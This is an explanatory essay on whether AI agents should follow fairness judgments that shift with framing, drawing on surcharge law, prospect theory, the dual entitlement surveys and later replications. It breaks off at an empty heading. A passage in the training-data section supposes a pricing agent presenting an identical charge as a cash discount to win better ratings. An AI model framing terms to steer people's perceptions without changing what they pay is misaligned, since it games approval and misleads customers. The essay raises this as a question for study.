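# Should AI agents respect human fairness judgments that depend on how gains and losses are framed?

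## The question and the ideas it rests on

People's judgments about fair prices and wages often depend on wording. Many object to an extra charge but accept the loss of a discount of the same size. Companies use AI systems to set prices, handle pay and advise shoppers, and developers train such systems partly on human judgments, so what the systems do can also depend on wording. The question is whether AI agents, meaning AI systems that take actions for someone, such as setting prices, bargaining or giving advice, should respect fairness judgments that change with wording. It draws on older work in psychology, economics and moral philosophy.

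A single set of prices can raise the question. A shop charges $100 for an item if the customer pays cash and $103 if they pay by card. The owner can present these prices on a sign in two ways.

| Sign | Posted price | Adjustment | Cash customer pays | Card customer pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card surcharge | $100 | add $3 for card | $100 | $103 |
| Cash discount | $103 | take off $3 for cash | $100 | $103 |

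Each buyer pays the same price under either sign, so someone who finds the surcharge unfair but the discount acceptable cannot be objecting to the price.

Whether a price difference is presented as a discount or a surcharge has had legal consequences. Under a New York statute, a store could price an item at $10.30 and charge cash customers $10.00, but could not price it at $10.00 and charge card customers $10.30, according to The Regulatory Review's *New York Law Regulates Business Owners’ Speech* (2017). The US Supreme Court held in 2017 that the statute regulated how merchants communicate prices, not the prices themselves (SCOTUSblog, *Expressions Hair Design v. Schneiderman*). New York's highest court then read the statute more narrowly, holding that a merchant complied by posting the full card price in dollars and cents (Justia, *Expressions Hair Design v. Schneiderman*, 2018).

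Australia made a similar distinction in October 2026. Bacudo (2026), in *Australia bans card payment surcharges on major networks*, reported that businesses could no longer add a surcharge to payments over eftpos (the domestic debit network), Mastercard or Visa. Shops may still offer a discount for cash if they display it clearly before the customer buys, according to guidance from the country's small-business ombudsman, ASBFEO (2026). The Reserve Bank of Australia had made the ban possible in its *Review of Merchant Card Payment Costs and Surcharging* (2026), which listed greater price transparency as a benefit to consumers. That reason concerns what buyers know when they decide, and it is important to distinguish it from the feeling that a surcharge is a penalty.

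### Reference points, losses and forgone gains

A reference point is the situation against which someone judges an outcome to be a gain or a loss. For a worker who has been earning $20 an hour, $20 is the natural reference point, and a new rate of $19 is a loss of a dollar. If her employer instead drops a planned raise to $21, she still earns $20. She has forgone a gain of a dollar but has lost nothing she already had.

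Loss aversion is the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) reported in *Choices, Values, and Frames* that most of the undergraduates they asked would not stake $10 on a coin toss if the prize was below $30. They had built loss aversion into prospect theory, their account of how people choose, in which people evaluate outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and pay much less attention to their total wealth.

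In a simplified version of the theory, v(x) is the value a person attaches to a change of x dollars from the reference point. It equals x when x is zero or more, and λx when x is negative, where λ is a number greater than 1. In the full theory, each further dollar also counts for less, but this hardly matters for $3. For illustration, the shop example uses λ = 2.

- With the surcharge sign, the reference price is $100. Cash customers are at the reference point and card customers are $3 below it, so the gap in value between the two ways of paying is v(0) − v(−3) = 6.
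- With the discount sign, the reference price is $103. Card customers are now at the reference point and cash customers are $3 above it, so the gap is v(3) − v(0) = 3.

The same three dollars weigh twice as much when they are presented as a surcharge as when they are presented as a discount. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, Tversky and Kahneman (1986) used this difference to explain why people find it easier to forgo a discount than to accept a surcharge, an observation they credited to the economist Richard Thaler. Thaler had also noticed that credit card industry lobbyists insisted that any price difference between cash and card be called a "cash discount."

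All of this concerns how strongly people feel about their own outcomes. Judging fairness is different, because a customer can dislike a loss intensely and still think the seller did nothing wrong. *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1986) reports telephone surveys about such judgments. Respondents more often called it unfair for a car dealer to add $200 to the list price than to withdraw a $200 discount.

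Their result is an example of a framing effect, in which the way a case is described changes how people judge it. Framing effects trouble theorists of rational choice because they appear to violate description invariance, a principle that hardly anyone rejects. It requires that two descriptions of the same case receive the same judgment. For example, an employee should rate a job offer the same whether it is described as paying $1,000 a week for 52 weeks or $52,000 a year.

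As Tversky and Kahneman stated it, the principle applies only to descriptions that the person choosing would, on reflection, recognize as two ways of putting the same problem. It requires such descriptions to lead to the same choice even when the person hasn't stopped to reflect. It therefore doesn't apply to someone who thinks the two cases really differ. Some people do think so about the shop, for instance because a posted price of $100 leads customers to expect to pay $100.

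The principle also applies to tax policy. Tversky and Kahneman described a classroom exercise by the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a tax table could take either the childless family or the family with two children as its starting point. Starting from the childless family, the difference in tax is an exemption for parents, and Schelling's students rejected a larger exemption for the rich than for the poor. Starting from the family with children, the same difference is an extra tax on the childless, and the students wanted the childless rich to pay more extra than the childless poor. These judgments conflict, because a larger extra tax on the childless rich is the same as a larger exemption for rich parents. Unlike the card customer, the students were judging how a government should treat other people, which is closer to judging how an AI agent behaves.

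### Seeing one version or both

How much researchers can conclude from a framing effect depends on how they collected the answers. In a between-subjects design, each participant sees one version of a case, and the researchers compare groups. In a within-subjects design, each participant sees every version, so the researchers can compare each person's answers across versions.

In the best-known framing experiment, which Kahneman and Tversky described in 1984, two separate groups chose between two programs against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group of 152 read that the first program would save 200 people for certain, while the second offered a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody; 72% chose the certain option. The other group, of 155, read the same options in terms of deaths, so the certain option became 400 people dying, and only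 22% chose it.

The gap between 72% and 22% is 50 percentage points, so if the two groups were alike to begin with, at least half of the participants would have chosen differently under the other wording. But each participant answered only one question, so none of them contradicted herself, and we can't tell from the figures what any of them would have thought of the two questions together.

Finding that out requires showing people both versions, which Tversky and Kahneman did on several occasions, and they discussed the answers with the respondents. Many still wanted to make the cautious choice when they read about lives saved and take the gamble when they read about lives lost, but they also wanted their answers to be consistent. Tversky and Kahneman compared the effect to a visual illusion, which still looks real after the viewer has measured the lines.

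A person who sees both versions may still not notice the connection. Kahneman and Tversky asked 132 undergraduates whether they would accept a gamble with a 10% chance to win $95 and a 90% chance to lose $5, and also whether they would pay $5 for a lottery ticket with a 10% chance to win $100. Either way, a player ends up $95 ahead or $5 behind. Although only a short filler problem separated the questions, 55 students answered them differently, and 42 of those said they would refuse the gamble but buy the ticket. The other 77, or 58%, gave the same answer to both.

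Comparing two problems can also change the answers that the comparison is meant to check. In another of Kahneman and Tversky's problems, people were more willing to replace a lost $10 theater ticket if they had first considered losing $10 in cash. Considering the lost ticket first had no effect on their answers about lost cash. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that the comparison had taught people that it makes sense to think of the lost ticket as lost cash. But participants may instead have felt pressure to look consistent when they saw two similar questions. Under either explanation, answers given after a comparison are different evidence from answers given without one.

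Kahneman and colleagues used a between-subjects design in their 1986 fairness surveys, so they never asked the same respondent two contrasting questions. The results show that wording affects the public's fairness judgments, but they don't show whether people would still judge the two cases differently after seeing both.

### How human judgments become training data

Value learning is the attempt to infer what people want or approve of from their choices, ratings or statements. Developers rely on it because nobody can write a rule in advance for every situation an AI system will meet.

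In one common method, the system produces several answers or proposed actions for the same situation, and people say which they prefer. Developers use these comparisons to train a second model, called a reward model, to score outputs, including ones no person has seen. They then adjust the original system so that it tends to produce outputs the reward model scores highly.

The usual formula for the middle stage is short. If the reward model gives option A the score s(A) and option B the score s(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

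P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(A) − s(B)))).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

This procedure can give two descriptions of the same price schedule different scores, because the reward model scores text and the two signs are worded differently. Suppose 700 of 1,000 raters who see the surcharge sign call it unfair, while 400 of another 1,000 who see the discount sign call it unfair. A reward model that predicts those ratings well will score the discount sign higher. Unless the developers deliberately show each rater both signs, they have in effect run a between-subjects experiment and trained the model on the result. The ratings also don't record whether raters objected to a hidden cost, a broken expectation or merely the word "surcharge".

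An agent that sets prices can present the same charge in two ways. If it is asked to recover a $3 card fee without annoying customers, it can post $103 with a $3 discount for cash instead of $100 with a $3 surcharge for cards. This can lead to better ratings, though customers pay the same either way. An agent that manages a payroll faces a similar choice when it has to save 5% of wage costs, since it can cut base pay or cancel a bonus of the same amount. Framing can also affect an agent's advice. Suppose two shoppers pay the same price by card. One asks whether the shop's $3 surcharge is fair, and the other asks whether it is fair that she missed the shop's $3 cash discount. An agent that answers as most people would may tell the first that the shop is behaving badly and the second that it is not.

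### What people judge and what an agent should do

All these cases raise both a descriptive question, what people judge to be fair, and a normative one, what an agent should do. Surveys and experiments can answer the first, but no survey alone can answer the second. Kahneman and colleagues called their approach "purely descriptive" and explained that they used "it is fair" as shorthand for saying that a substantial majority of the people studied thought so.

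Moving from the first question to the second requires an additional premise. One possible premise is that an agent should do what most of the affected people consider fair. Another is that it should do what they would consider fair after seeing every description of the case. An agent could choose different signs for the same shop depending on which premise it follows, and survey data like those from 1986 don't support one premise over the other.

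In their 1984 paper, Kahneman and Tversky expressed both of the intuitions behind this question. They presumed that "people should be entitled to their own values", including a stronger dislike of losses. They also held that rational choice requires invariance, meaning that preferences should not change with how the options are described, and warned that the way people ordinarily value gains and losses leads to choices nobody could defend. They were writing about individuals choosing for themselves, so neither remark settles how an AI agent should treat other people.

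One of three broad answers is that an agent could follow the judgments as they stand. It would then treat a surcharge as worse than losing an equal discount, and a pay cut as worse than a cancelled bonus, because the people affected see them that way.

An agent could instead correct the judgments, which psychologists call debiasing when they regard the wording's influence as an error. It would give both of the shop's signs the same fairness score, based only on who pays what. Invariance alone does not determine that score. If raters condemn the surcharge and accept the discount, the agent could condemn both, accept both or take a position in between, and it needs another reason to choose among these.

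The remaining answer is to honor some of these judgments and correct others. An agent might respect a worker's objection to a pay cut because she had planned her rent around the old wage, but disregard a customer's objection that disappears once he sees both signs side by side. The agent would need a test for telling such cases apart that it can apply with the information it has at the time.

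## Dual entitlement: the fairness rule people apply to prices and wages

Whether an agent should follow, correct or sort the public's fairness judgments depends partly on whether those judgments have a pattern. If people merely disliked the word "surcharge", there would be little to respect. In their 1986 surveys, Kahneman and colleagues found that most answers fit a rule they called dual entitlement, under which customers and workers are entitled to the terms they are used to, and the firm is entitled to its usual profit.

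For the surveys, interviewers telephoned randomly selected residents of Toronto and Vancouver between May 1984 and July 1985. Each interview lasted about ten minutes and included at most five fairness questions. The interviewer described something a shop, landlord or employer had done, and the respondent rated it completely fair, acceptable, somewhat unfair or very unfair. The published figures combine the first two ratings as "acceptable" and the last two as "unfair". In a lecture published by the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, Thaler recalled that a government-sponsored polling bureau let the team ask three versions of five questions each week, with about 100 answers to each version. With 100 answers, chance can move a percentage by about ten points in either direction. Most of the differences that support the rule are around 30 points or larger.

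### The rule

In Kahneman and colleagues' account of dual entitlement, customers, tenants and workers are entitled to the terms of the reference transaction, meaning the earlier or usual price, rent or wage. The firm is entitled to its reference profit, the profit it made on those terms. It may not arbitrarily charge more or pay less than the reference terms to increase its profit. But if something threatens its reference profit, it may set new terms that protect that profit at the other side's expense.

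In a simplified version of the rule for prices, suppose a shop had been selling an item for p₀ when the item cost the shop c₀, and it now charges p₁ when the cost is c₁.

- The customer's outcome is p₀ − p₁, which is negative if the price has gone up.
- The firm's outcome is (p₁ − c₁) − (p₀ − c₀), the change in its profit on the item.

The new price is unfair if the customer's outcome is negative and the firm's is positive. The highest fair price is therefore p₀ + max(0, c₁ − c₀), which means the firm may add any increase in cost to the old price but does not have to subtract a decrease. Four of the survey questions show how this works.

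| What the firm did | Customer's outcome | Firm's outcome | Verdict under the rule | Respondents who called it unfair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raised snow shovels from $15 to $20 the morning after a snowstorm | −$5 | +$5 | unfair | 82% |
| Raised lettuce by 30 cents when the wholesale price rose by 30 cents | −$0.30 | $0 | acceptable | 21% |
| Cut the price of a table by $20 when it became $40 cheaper to make | +$20 | +$20 | acceptable | 21% |
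| Kept the price of a table the same when it became $20 cheaper to make | $0 | +$20 | acceptable | 47% |

The rule predicts the majority view in all four cases, though the majority in the last is narrow. Applying the rule requires knowing three things, each of which people can dispute: the reference terms, what each side gained or lost compared with them, and what prompted the change.

### Which terms count as the reference

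When people have dealt with each other before, the reference is normally their most recent price, wage or rent, unless they explicitly agreed that it was temporary. For a new deal, people look at what competitors charge or pay.

Two survey questions about a photocopying shop show how much this matters. The shop's only employee has worked there for six months at $9 an hour. Business is satisfactory, but a local factory has closed, and other small shops have hired reliable workers for similar jobs at $7. In one version, the owner cuts the employee's wage to $7, and 83% of respondents called this unfair. In the other, the employee leaves and the owner pays a replacement $7, which only 27% called unfair. The shop saves $2 an hour either way, but the replacement never earned $9 there and so has no claim to it. *Fairness and the Assumptions of Economics* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1986), a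 companion paper, reported that 49% rated the cut very unfair and only 4% completely fair.

A worker can lose the claim to their current wage, even with the same boss, if the work changes. In another question, a house painter who pays two assistants $9 an hour moves into landscaping, where the going wage is lower, and pays them $7. Only 37% called that unfair. Similarly, respondents could accept a rent increase for a new tenant that they would reject for a tenant renewing a lease. Yet few thought it unfair for a landlord to sell the home to someone who planned to raise the sitting tenant's rent. The tenant still ends up paying more, so people object to the current landlord imposing the increase, but don't think the tenant must be protected from harm.

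A case can have more than one plausible reference. When competitors raise wages, a firm that keeps its own wages unchanged pays its usual rate but less than the new market rate, and some people will call that unfair. So people who accept the same rule can disagree about how it applies.

### Losses and forgone gains

In three pairs of questions, the amount of money was about the same, but people were likely to see one version as a loss and the other as a forgone gain. A separate group answered each version.

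| Presented as a loss | Unfair | Presented as a smaller gain | Unfair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dealer starts charging $200 above list price for a scarce car | 71% | A dealer stops giving a $200 discount from list price on a scarce car | 42% |
| A company cuts pay by 7% when there is no inflation | 62% | A company raises pay by 5% when inflation is 12% | 22% |
| A company cuts wages by 10% | 61% | A company drops its annual 10% bonus | 20% |

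In the car questions, a shortage meant buyers had to wait two months for delivery, and both dealers took advantage of it to charge $200 more than before. Kahneman and colleagues explained the gap in responses by which price people use as a reference. If a dealer has always sold at list price, that price is the obvious reference, and anything above it is a loss to the buyer. If the dealer has been giving a discount, buyers can treat either the discounted price or the list price as normal, and those who choose the list price have only lost a bargain. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017), describing Thaler's Nobel-winning work in economics, attributed the gap to loss aversion. Loss aversion can only produce the gap if some people take the list price as their reference, so the two explanations work together. The 42% who objected to the end of the discount may have taken the discounted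 price as their reference.

In the wage questions, a 5% raise during 12% inflation reduces what the wage can buy by about 6%, since 1.05 divided by 1.12 is roughly 0.94. A 7% cut with stable prices is nearly the same loss, yet the share of people who called the raise unfair was 40 points lower than the share who called the cut unfair. Kahneman and his co-authors wrote that "form appears to overwhelm substance" in effects like this one. Economists call the effect money illusion, a tendency to think in dollars and overlook what the dollars will buy.

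In both versions of the bonus question, the workers' total income had been about average for the community and the company's business had stopped growing. Respondents therefore couldn't have accepted the lost bonus on the grounds that those workers had been unusually well paid, but they may still have thought that workers rely on wages more than on a bonus. The two car dealer cases also differ in substance, because one dealer ends up charging more than list price and the other does not. Each pair therefore describes two different situations, unlike the two signs for a shop's cash and card prices, which describe the same facts in different ways.

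### What prompted the change

Respondents gave firms wide latitude to protect their profits. In one question, a landlord whose costs had risen substantially raised the rent to cover them, even though his tenant lived on a fixed income and would have to move. Only 25% called this unfair, and 39% rated it completely fair. Kahneman and colleagues concluded that the rules behind such answers do not reflect norms of charity or concern about who has more money.

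The same applied to employers. When a company in an area of severe unemployment cut wages by 5%, 77% called it unfair if the company had been making money, but only 32% did if it had been losing money. However, the loss has to come from the transaction in question. Respondents thought it unfair for a landlord to raise the rent to make up for lost income from elsewhere, but 62% accepted a higher rent in one of two otherwise identical buildings because its foundation had cost more. They also considered what the particular goods being sold had cost. When a grocer heard that the wholesale price of peanut butter had risen and immediately raised the price of jars already in stock, 79% called it unfair.

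Respondents were much stricter about firms that used a shortage or a captive customer to charge more. Some 63% objected when the only grocer with Red Delicious apples raised their price by 25%, even though other varieties were plentiful. When a landlord charged an extra $40 a month after learning that the tenant had taken a job nearby and was unlikely to move, 91% objected. The size of the increase sometimes made little difference. When a grocery chain charged more in a town where it had no competition, respondents objected about as often to prices 5% higher as to prices 10% or 15% higher.

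A question about a doll directly tests whether people object to the customer's loss alone or to the firm's gain from it. A store that has been sold out of popular Cabbage Patch dolls for a month finds one more and auctions it the week before Christmas. About 74% of respondents called this unfair, but only 21% did when the question added that the proceeds would go to UNICEF. The winning bidder would pay a high price in either case, so the difference must come from who gets the money. This fits the rule, under which a customer's loss is unfair only when the firm profits from it.

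People don't object to every high price, though. Someone who sells shares for twice what they cost a month earlier attracts admiration and envy. Kahneman and his co-authors suggested that goods with an active resale market are an exception because the buyer could resell them at the higher price, and so does not seem to lose.

Economists find it hard to justify the distinction between protecting a profit and exploiting a shortage. An employer who keeps paying $9 an hour when others would do the job for $7 gives up $2 an hour, which standard theory treats like a $2 increase in costs. Respondents expected the employer to keep paying $9, but would have let a firm pass on an actual cost increase in full.

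Some firms appear to have acted on the same distinction. During a severe gasoline shortage on the US West Coast in 1920, Standard Oil of California rationed fuel and kept its prices unchanged, although the government had neither imposed nor threatened price controls. Prices were higher in the East, where there was no shortage but companies paid more for crude oil. Kahneman and his co-authors cited research by Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode, who found from confidential company documents that Standard Oil's officers wanted to appear fair. That motive could be concern for reputation as easily as belief in the rule.

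### The test against a cost-plus rule

Many of these answers also fit a simpler rule, that a fair price is the firm's cost plus a fixed markup. Under either rule, a price may rise with costs but not with demand. When costs fall, however, a cost-plus rule requires the price to fall too, whereas dual entitlement lets the firm keep the saving as long as the customer pays no more than before.

Kahneman and colleagues initially hypothesized that the public follows the cost-plus rule, and tested this with 975 responses from Toronto residents. In the scenario, a seller of $150 tables finds a way to save $20 on each one. Depending on the version, the seller was a factory, a carpenter working alone, a wholesaler or a furniture store, and the saving came from cheaper supplies or greater efficiency. The interviewer asked whether fairness required a different price and, if so, what price would be fair.

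When supplies became cheaper, between 47% and 63% of respondents, depending on the seller, said that the price did not have to change. Only 19% to 34% named a price of $130 or less, as a cost-plus rule would require. The results were similar when the saving came from greater efficiency, except for the factory, where 40% gave a cost-plus answer and 35% said the price did not have to change. Across all versions, the average fair price was between about $140 and $146, which would return roughly $4 to $10 of the $20 saving to customers.

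These figures are strong evidence against a strict cost-plus rule. They are weaker evidence that a firm may fairly keep everything it saves, since opinion was split almost evenly here and in the later question about the $200 table. *Pricing under Fairness Concerns* (Eyster, Madarász and Michaillat, 2019) also cites later surveys in which people did expect prices to fall with costs.

The table survey also led the team to stop showing respondents contrasting cases together. Each respondent had answered about both sources of saving, one after the other, and two-thirds named the same fair price for both. Of the rest, 62% set a lower price when the saving came from cheaper supplies, apparently because they thought a firm deserved to keep more of what it gained through its own efficiency. But this difference did not appear when the researchers compared separate groups that had each considered only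 one source.

Kahneman and colleagues called a rule weak if it affects judgments only when people compare cases, and strong if it affects them without comparison. They illustrated this with two prizes, a week in Paris and a week in Paris plus a dollar. Anyone offered a choice would take the extra dollar, but people rating one prize at a time would value both the same. Because they wanted to predict which actions the public would condemn, Kahneman and colleagues looked for strong rules and gave contrasting questions to different people from then on. They accepted that respondents might follow a cost-plus rule if asked to consider cost increases and decreases together.

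### Normal terms and just terms

Kahneman and colleagues offered their rules only as a description of public opinion, and some groups hold different opinions. In the Chicago Booth lecture, Thaler said that 72% of a recent class of his MBA students found the snow-shovel price increase acceptable, compared with 18% of the Canadians surveyed. The students had learned in their economics courses that raising the price was the right answer. Kahneman and colleagues thought people elsewhere would probably also see many profitable actions as unfair, but that the detailed rules might vary between cultures.

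A more serious limit is that the reference transaction may itself be unfair. The surveys covered only cases in which nobody questioned the fairness of the earlier terms, and Kahneman and colleagues wrote that the reference transaction matters "because it is normal, not necessarily because it is just". If an employer has always underpaid a worker, dual entitlement protects her from a further cut but does not by itself entitle her to a decent wage. People also adapt, so terms that seem unfair at first can become the reference. The team suggested that a practice such as charging more than list price for a popular car might spread until it became the norm and no longer seemed unfair.

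Firms can take advantage of this, and they have good reason to, since many customers said they would switch stores to avoid an unfair one. Kahneman and colleagues predicted that firms would often lower prices through discounts rather than cut the list price, because customers resist the end of a discount less than an increase in the list price. A shop that plans to charge more in the spring can therefore post the spring price in the winter and take a temporary discount off it. Kahneman and colleagues also expected employers that pay partly in bonuses to have an easier time reducing pay when business is slow.

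## How well the fairness findings have been replicated

An agent that followed dual entitlement today would be assuming that people in other countries, buying other goods forty years later, still judge prices as the Canadians in the original surveys did. Researchers have since repeated some of the original questions and asked many related ones. Their results bear on three claims that the theory combines:

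- A price increase that follows higher costs seems fairer than one that follows higher demand.
- Imposing a loss seems less fair than withholding a gain of the same size.
- The label alone matters, so the same prices seem less fair when the seller calls the difference a surcharge than when the seller calls it a discount.

There is strong evidence that people accept higher costs as a reason for a price increase more readily than higher demand, although the size of the difference varies widely. The evidence on losses and forgone gains is moderate at best, because it still rests mainly on the large gaps in the 1986 surveys. The evidence that a label alone changes fairness judgments is weak. Most researchers who studied surcharges either compared a charge with no charge or measured how people paid rather than what they thought was fair.

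### Higher costs and higher demand

Snir, Levy and colleagues (2024), in *Price Gouging or Market Forces?*, surveyed 904 people in the United States and 1,043 in Israel in November and December 2020, when the pandemic had pushed up many prices. Respondents rated price increases of about 30% on the four-point scale from 1986. The American survey covered face masks, hand sanitizer, toilet paper, chicken and Dijon mustard. The Israeli survey replaced toilet paper with eggs, which had been in short supply there. Mustard served as a control because the pandemic had not disrupted its supply or demand.

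For each good, a respondent read only one of three versions. Demand had risen in one, lockdowns had caused a supply shortage in another, and the third gave no reason.

| Reason for the increase | US respondents who found it unacceptable | Israeli respondents who found it unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Supply shortage | 45.71% | 67.52% |
| Higher demand | 56.27% | 82.41% |
| None given | 56.90% | 82.32% |

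Respondents in both countries objected less to the supply-driven price increase than to the demand-driven one for every good. The difference was about 11 percentage points in the United States and 15 in Israel. It had been far larger in Canada, where 82% condemned the snow-shovel increase and 21% condemned the lettuce increase.

The wording may explain part of this. The lettuce question made clear that the grocer gained nothing. A shortage doesn't necessarily raise what a shop pays, so a shop that charges 30% more during a shortage may be protecting its profit or adding to it. Someone who fully accepted dual entitlement could therefore still object, and the survey may understate how acceptable people find a price rise that only covers higher costs.

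When respondents were given no reason for a price increase, they judged it almost exactly as they judged one driven by demand. A pricing agent that raises prices because of costs but doesn't say so is therefore likely to get the same reaction as one that is exploiting demand.

The kind of cost also matters. *Pricing Fairness in a Pandemic*, by Friedman and Toubia, reports online studies run between May and September 2020 that asked people about hotels and airlines charging more because of new hygiene measures. People judged the increase fairer when the measures raised costs directly, as extra cleaning staff do, than when they raised costs indirectly, as when a hotel leaves rooms empty for social distancing and spreads its expenses over fewer guests. Both kinds of measure raise the cost per guest, and under the simple version of dual entitlement, the hotel could fairly pass on either. People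 seem to want a visible connection between the extra cost and what they are buying. The 1986 respondents made a similar distinction when judging landlords' costs.

### Repeating the original questions

In May 2020, Buccafusco, Hemel and Talley asked 65 Americans the snow-shovel question in its original words (*Price Gouging in a Pandemic*, 2021). Fewer than half called the increase from $15 to $20 unfair. A sample of 65 has a margin of error of about 12 points, which is too small to explain the gap between this result and the 82% who called the increase unfair in Canada.

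Buccafusco and colleagues copied the question exactly, but not the procedure. Each American rated three versions in random order, with the shop keeping the price at $15, raising it to $20 or raising it to $50. The Canadians heard only one version. Elsewhere in the study, people accepted a moderate increase much more readily if they had already considered a large one, and $20 looks modest next to $50. The Americans also answered online, and Buccafusco and colleagues acknowledged that their sample and method might have produced the difference. They added that the Canadian sample could also have produced it, because it consisted of people who happened to answer their telephones in the evening.

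None of the American versions mentioned higher costs. The study therefore suggests that people object less to profiting from demand than they once did, but it can't show whether higher costs still excuse an increase. People's tolerance also has limits, since the increase to $50 drew about as much disapproval as the increase to $20 had in Canada.

Earlier surveys, which Buccafusco and colleagues reviewed, came much closer to the Canadian results. Bruno Frey and Werner Pommerehne asked the shovel question in Switzerland and West Germany in 1987, and 83% of respondents called the increase unfair. In 1990 Robert Shiller and his co-authors asked people in Moscow and New York about florists who raise their prices on a holiday when demand is high. In Moscow 66% objected, close to the 68% in New York, although Moscow had lived under central planning for decades.

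Chinese and Swiss respondents objected to auctions less often than Canadians had, but their answers also depended on who received the money. In 2008 Yue Gao asked people in both countries about a store that auctions its last doll, replacing the original Cabbage Patch doll with a Barbie. Only 36% of the Chinese respondents and 32% of the Swiss called the auction unfair, about half the Canadian share. When the proceeds went to charity, the figures fell to 7% and 6%.

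American respondents also cared about how the seller used the profit. When a supermarket raised the price of a bottle of hand sanitizer from $3 to $4, fewer than half called it unfair. When a sign promised that all the profit from the increase would fund paid leave for workers affected by Covid-19, fewer than a fifth called it unfair. But fewer than a fifth thought it fair for the supermarket to sell its remaining bottles to the highest bidder, while 97% accepted a limit of one bottle per customer.

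Changing business practice could explain why disapproval of the same act rises and falls. In the 1980s, Kahneman and colleagues asked one sample what fairness required of a firm and another what the firm would do. The two samples gave similar answers, which the researchers took as a sign that people partly adapt their idea of fairness to what firms normally do. Prices that rise with demand have since become routine for stadium tickets, flights and shared rides. Buccafusco and colleagues noted that this could have made people more used to such increases, or more suspicious of them.

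### Differences between countries, goods and sellers

The pandemic surveys found differences between goods that the simple rule does not predict. Across all three versions, 68% of Snir and colleagues' American respondents objected to the price increases for toilet paper and hand sanitizer, 52% to the increase for face masks, 40% to that for mustard and 37% to that for chicken. Most of them rejected even the supply-driven increases for toilet paper (68%) and hand sanitizer (55%).

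Respondents also rated how important each good was to them, on a scale from 1 to 5. In the United States, they were about three percentage points more likely to call a price increase unacceptable for each extra point of importance. In Israel the link was much weaker. Israelis rated mustard the least important of the five goods, yet 78% objected when its price rose, close to the 83% who objected for eggs.

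Buccafusco and colleagues found no such difference between necessities and luxuries. Respondents reacted in broadly the same way whether the supermarket raised the price of hand sanitizer or potato chips. But only 67 people rated the potato chips, so the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

Snir and colleagues suggested that Israelis may object to almost any price increase because they already consider their country expensive, and prices there were about 20% above the OECD average. But some of the national difference may come from who answered the survey. The Americans were recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, while the Israelis were recruited through a business-news website and social media.

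This variation, whatever causes it, matters to an agent that applies a majority standard. On average, 46% of the American respondents objected to a 30% price increase during a shortage, compared with 68% of the Israelis, so the agent would accept the increase for the Americans but reject it for the Israelis. Within the United States, it would accept the increase for chicken but not for toilet paper. An agent that had learned the general rule, but not how people in a given place apply it to a given product, would often misjudge the majority's view.

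Culture may also affect what people expect of firms when costs fall. Buccafusco and colleagues cite research by Haipeng Chen and co-authors, who found that consumers in Singapore reacted more negatively than Americans to firms that pass on cost increases but keep their savings. The idea that people accept firms keeping these savings was already the least well supported part of dual entitlement in the Canadian surveys.

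People also consider who is raising the price. Jauernig, Uhl and Pies (2024), in *When Goliath sells to David*, described two pandemic scenarios, one in which a caregiver's wage rose by 30% and one in which a face-mask wholesaler's price did. In both, a hospital badly needed what the seller offered. Participants judged the caregiver's increase to be fairer. The researchers tested several explanations and found that perceived power accounted for the difference, while the seller's apparent intentions and assumed wealth did not. Participants found a deal less fair when they thought the seller was more powerful.

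If dual entitlement applied equally to all sellers, both increases would be unfair, because in each case the seller gains from a surge in demand and the hospital loses. A defender of the theory could reply that Kahneman and colleagues wrote their rule for firms and never said that a worker may not profit from a shortage of labor. This reply defends the theory, but it also means that the theory covers only part of what people think is fair. In 1986, people's answers had not seemed to depend on who was better off, but the pandemic results suggest that people sometimes favor the weaker party.

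### Losses and forgone gains

The claim that a loss seems less fair than an equal forgone gain came from the 1986 pairs of questions about car prices, bonuses and inflation. The gap within each pair is so large that chance is unlikely to explain it.

Direct replications of any of the three pairs are hard to find, although one may exist. This gap is serious because the snow-shovel results show that answers to a famous question can change a lot. Disapproval of both versions in a pair might have fallen by the same amount, leaving the difference unchanged. Or people who have grown used to variable pay and constant discounts might now see less difference between a wage and a bonus. Nobody can tell from the original figures which of these has happened.

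One of Friedman and Toubia's experiments comes fairly close to a new test. They told 344 people about a yoga studio that had to stop teaching indoors because of the pandemic and kept its regular price. In one version, the studio moved its classes online, where customers valued them $5 less than before, and its costs stayed the same. In the other, the studio moved its classes to a covered patio, where customers valued them as much as before, and its costs fell by $5 per customer.

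The online customers lost $5 in value, while the patio customers missed out on a $5 saving that the studio could have passed on. On a nine-point scale from completely unfair to completely fair, participants rated the studio 5.95 on average for the loss and 6.57 for keeping the saving. They judged the loss more harshly even though the studio made no extra money from it and earned $5 more per customer by keeping the saving.

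This modestly supports the claim. The difference was a little over a quarter of a standard deviation, which statisticians usually call small, and both averages were on the fair side of the scale. The two were also different kinds of class, and some participants may have thought an online class should cost less.

The result also shows that the simplified rule is incomplete, because it includes only what customers pay and what the firm earns. By that measure, the online customers neither gained nor lost, since the price hadn't changed. Friedman and Toubia proposed including what customers get for their money in the reference, and the people in their study appear to have done so.

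In another experiment, they asked about a university that moved its classes online and kept tuition unchanged. The average rating was 5.30 when the university's costs had stayed the same and 4.46 when some of them had fallen. Students received less in both versions, but the university gained only in the second. As with the doll auction, people minded more when the seller profited from the buyer's loss.

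Other replications bear on the claim less directly. Some concern mental accounting, the way people sort and keep track of their own money. In *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms*, a registered study with 1,007 participants, Li and Feldman tried to replicate 17 problems from a 1999 review by Thaler. They found support for 12 of the problems, mixed results for three and no support for two. The successful replications make it more credible that people think in gains and losses, but someone can treat her own money this way without judging employers or car dealers by the same standard.

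The evidence is also mixed on whether agreed terms create a sense of entitlement that affects behavior. In some economic experiments, a buyer and a seller sign either a rigid contract that fixes the price or a flexible one that leaves it open within limits. A seller who feels shortchanged can respond by doing worse work. In a replication of one such experiment, *Contracts as reference points* (2021), sellers again did worse work more often under flexible contracts. But the replication did not clearly support the idea that people see terms as fairer when competition has set them. This unclear result is relevant to dual entitlement, which also holds that people take market terms as the reference for a new deal.

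### The dispute over card surcharges

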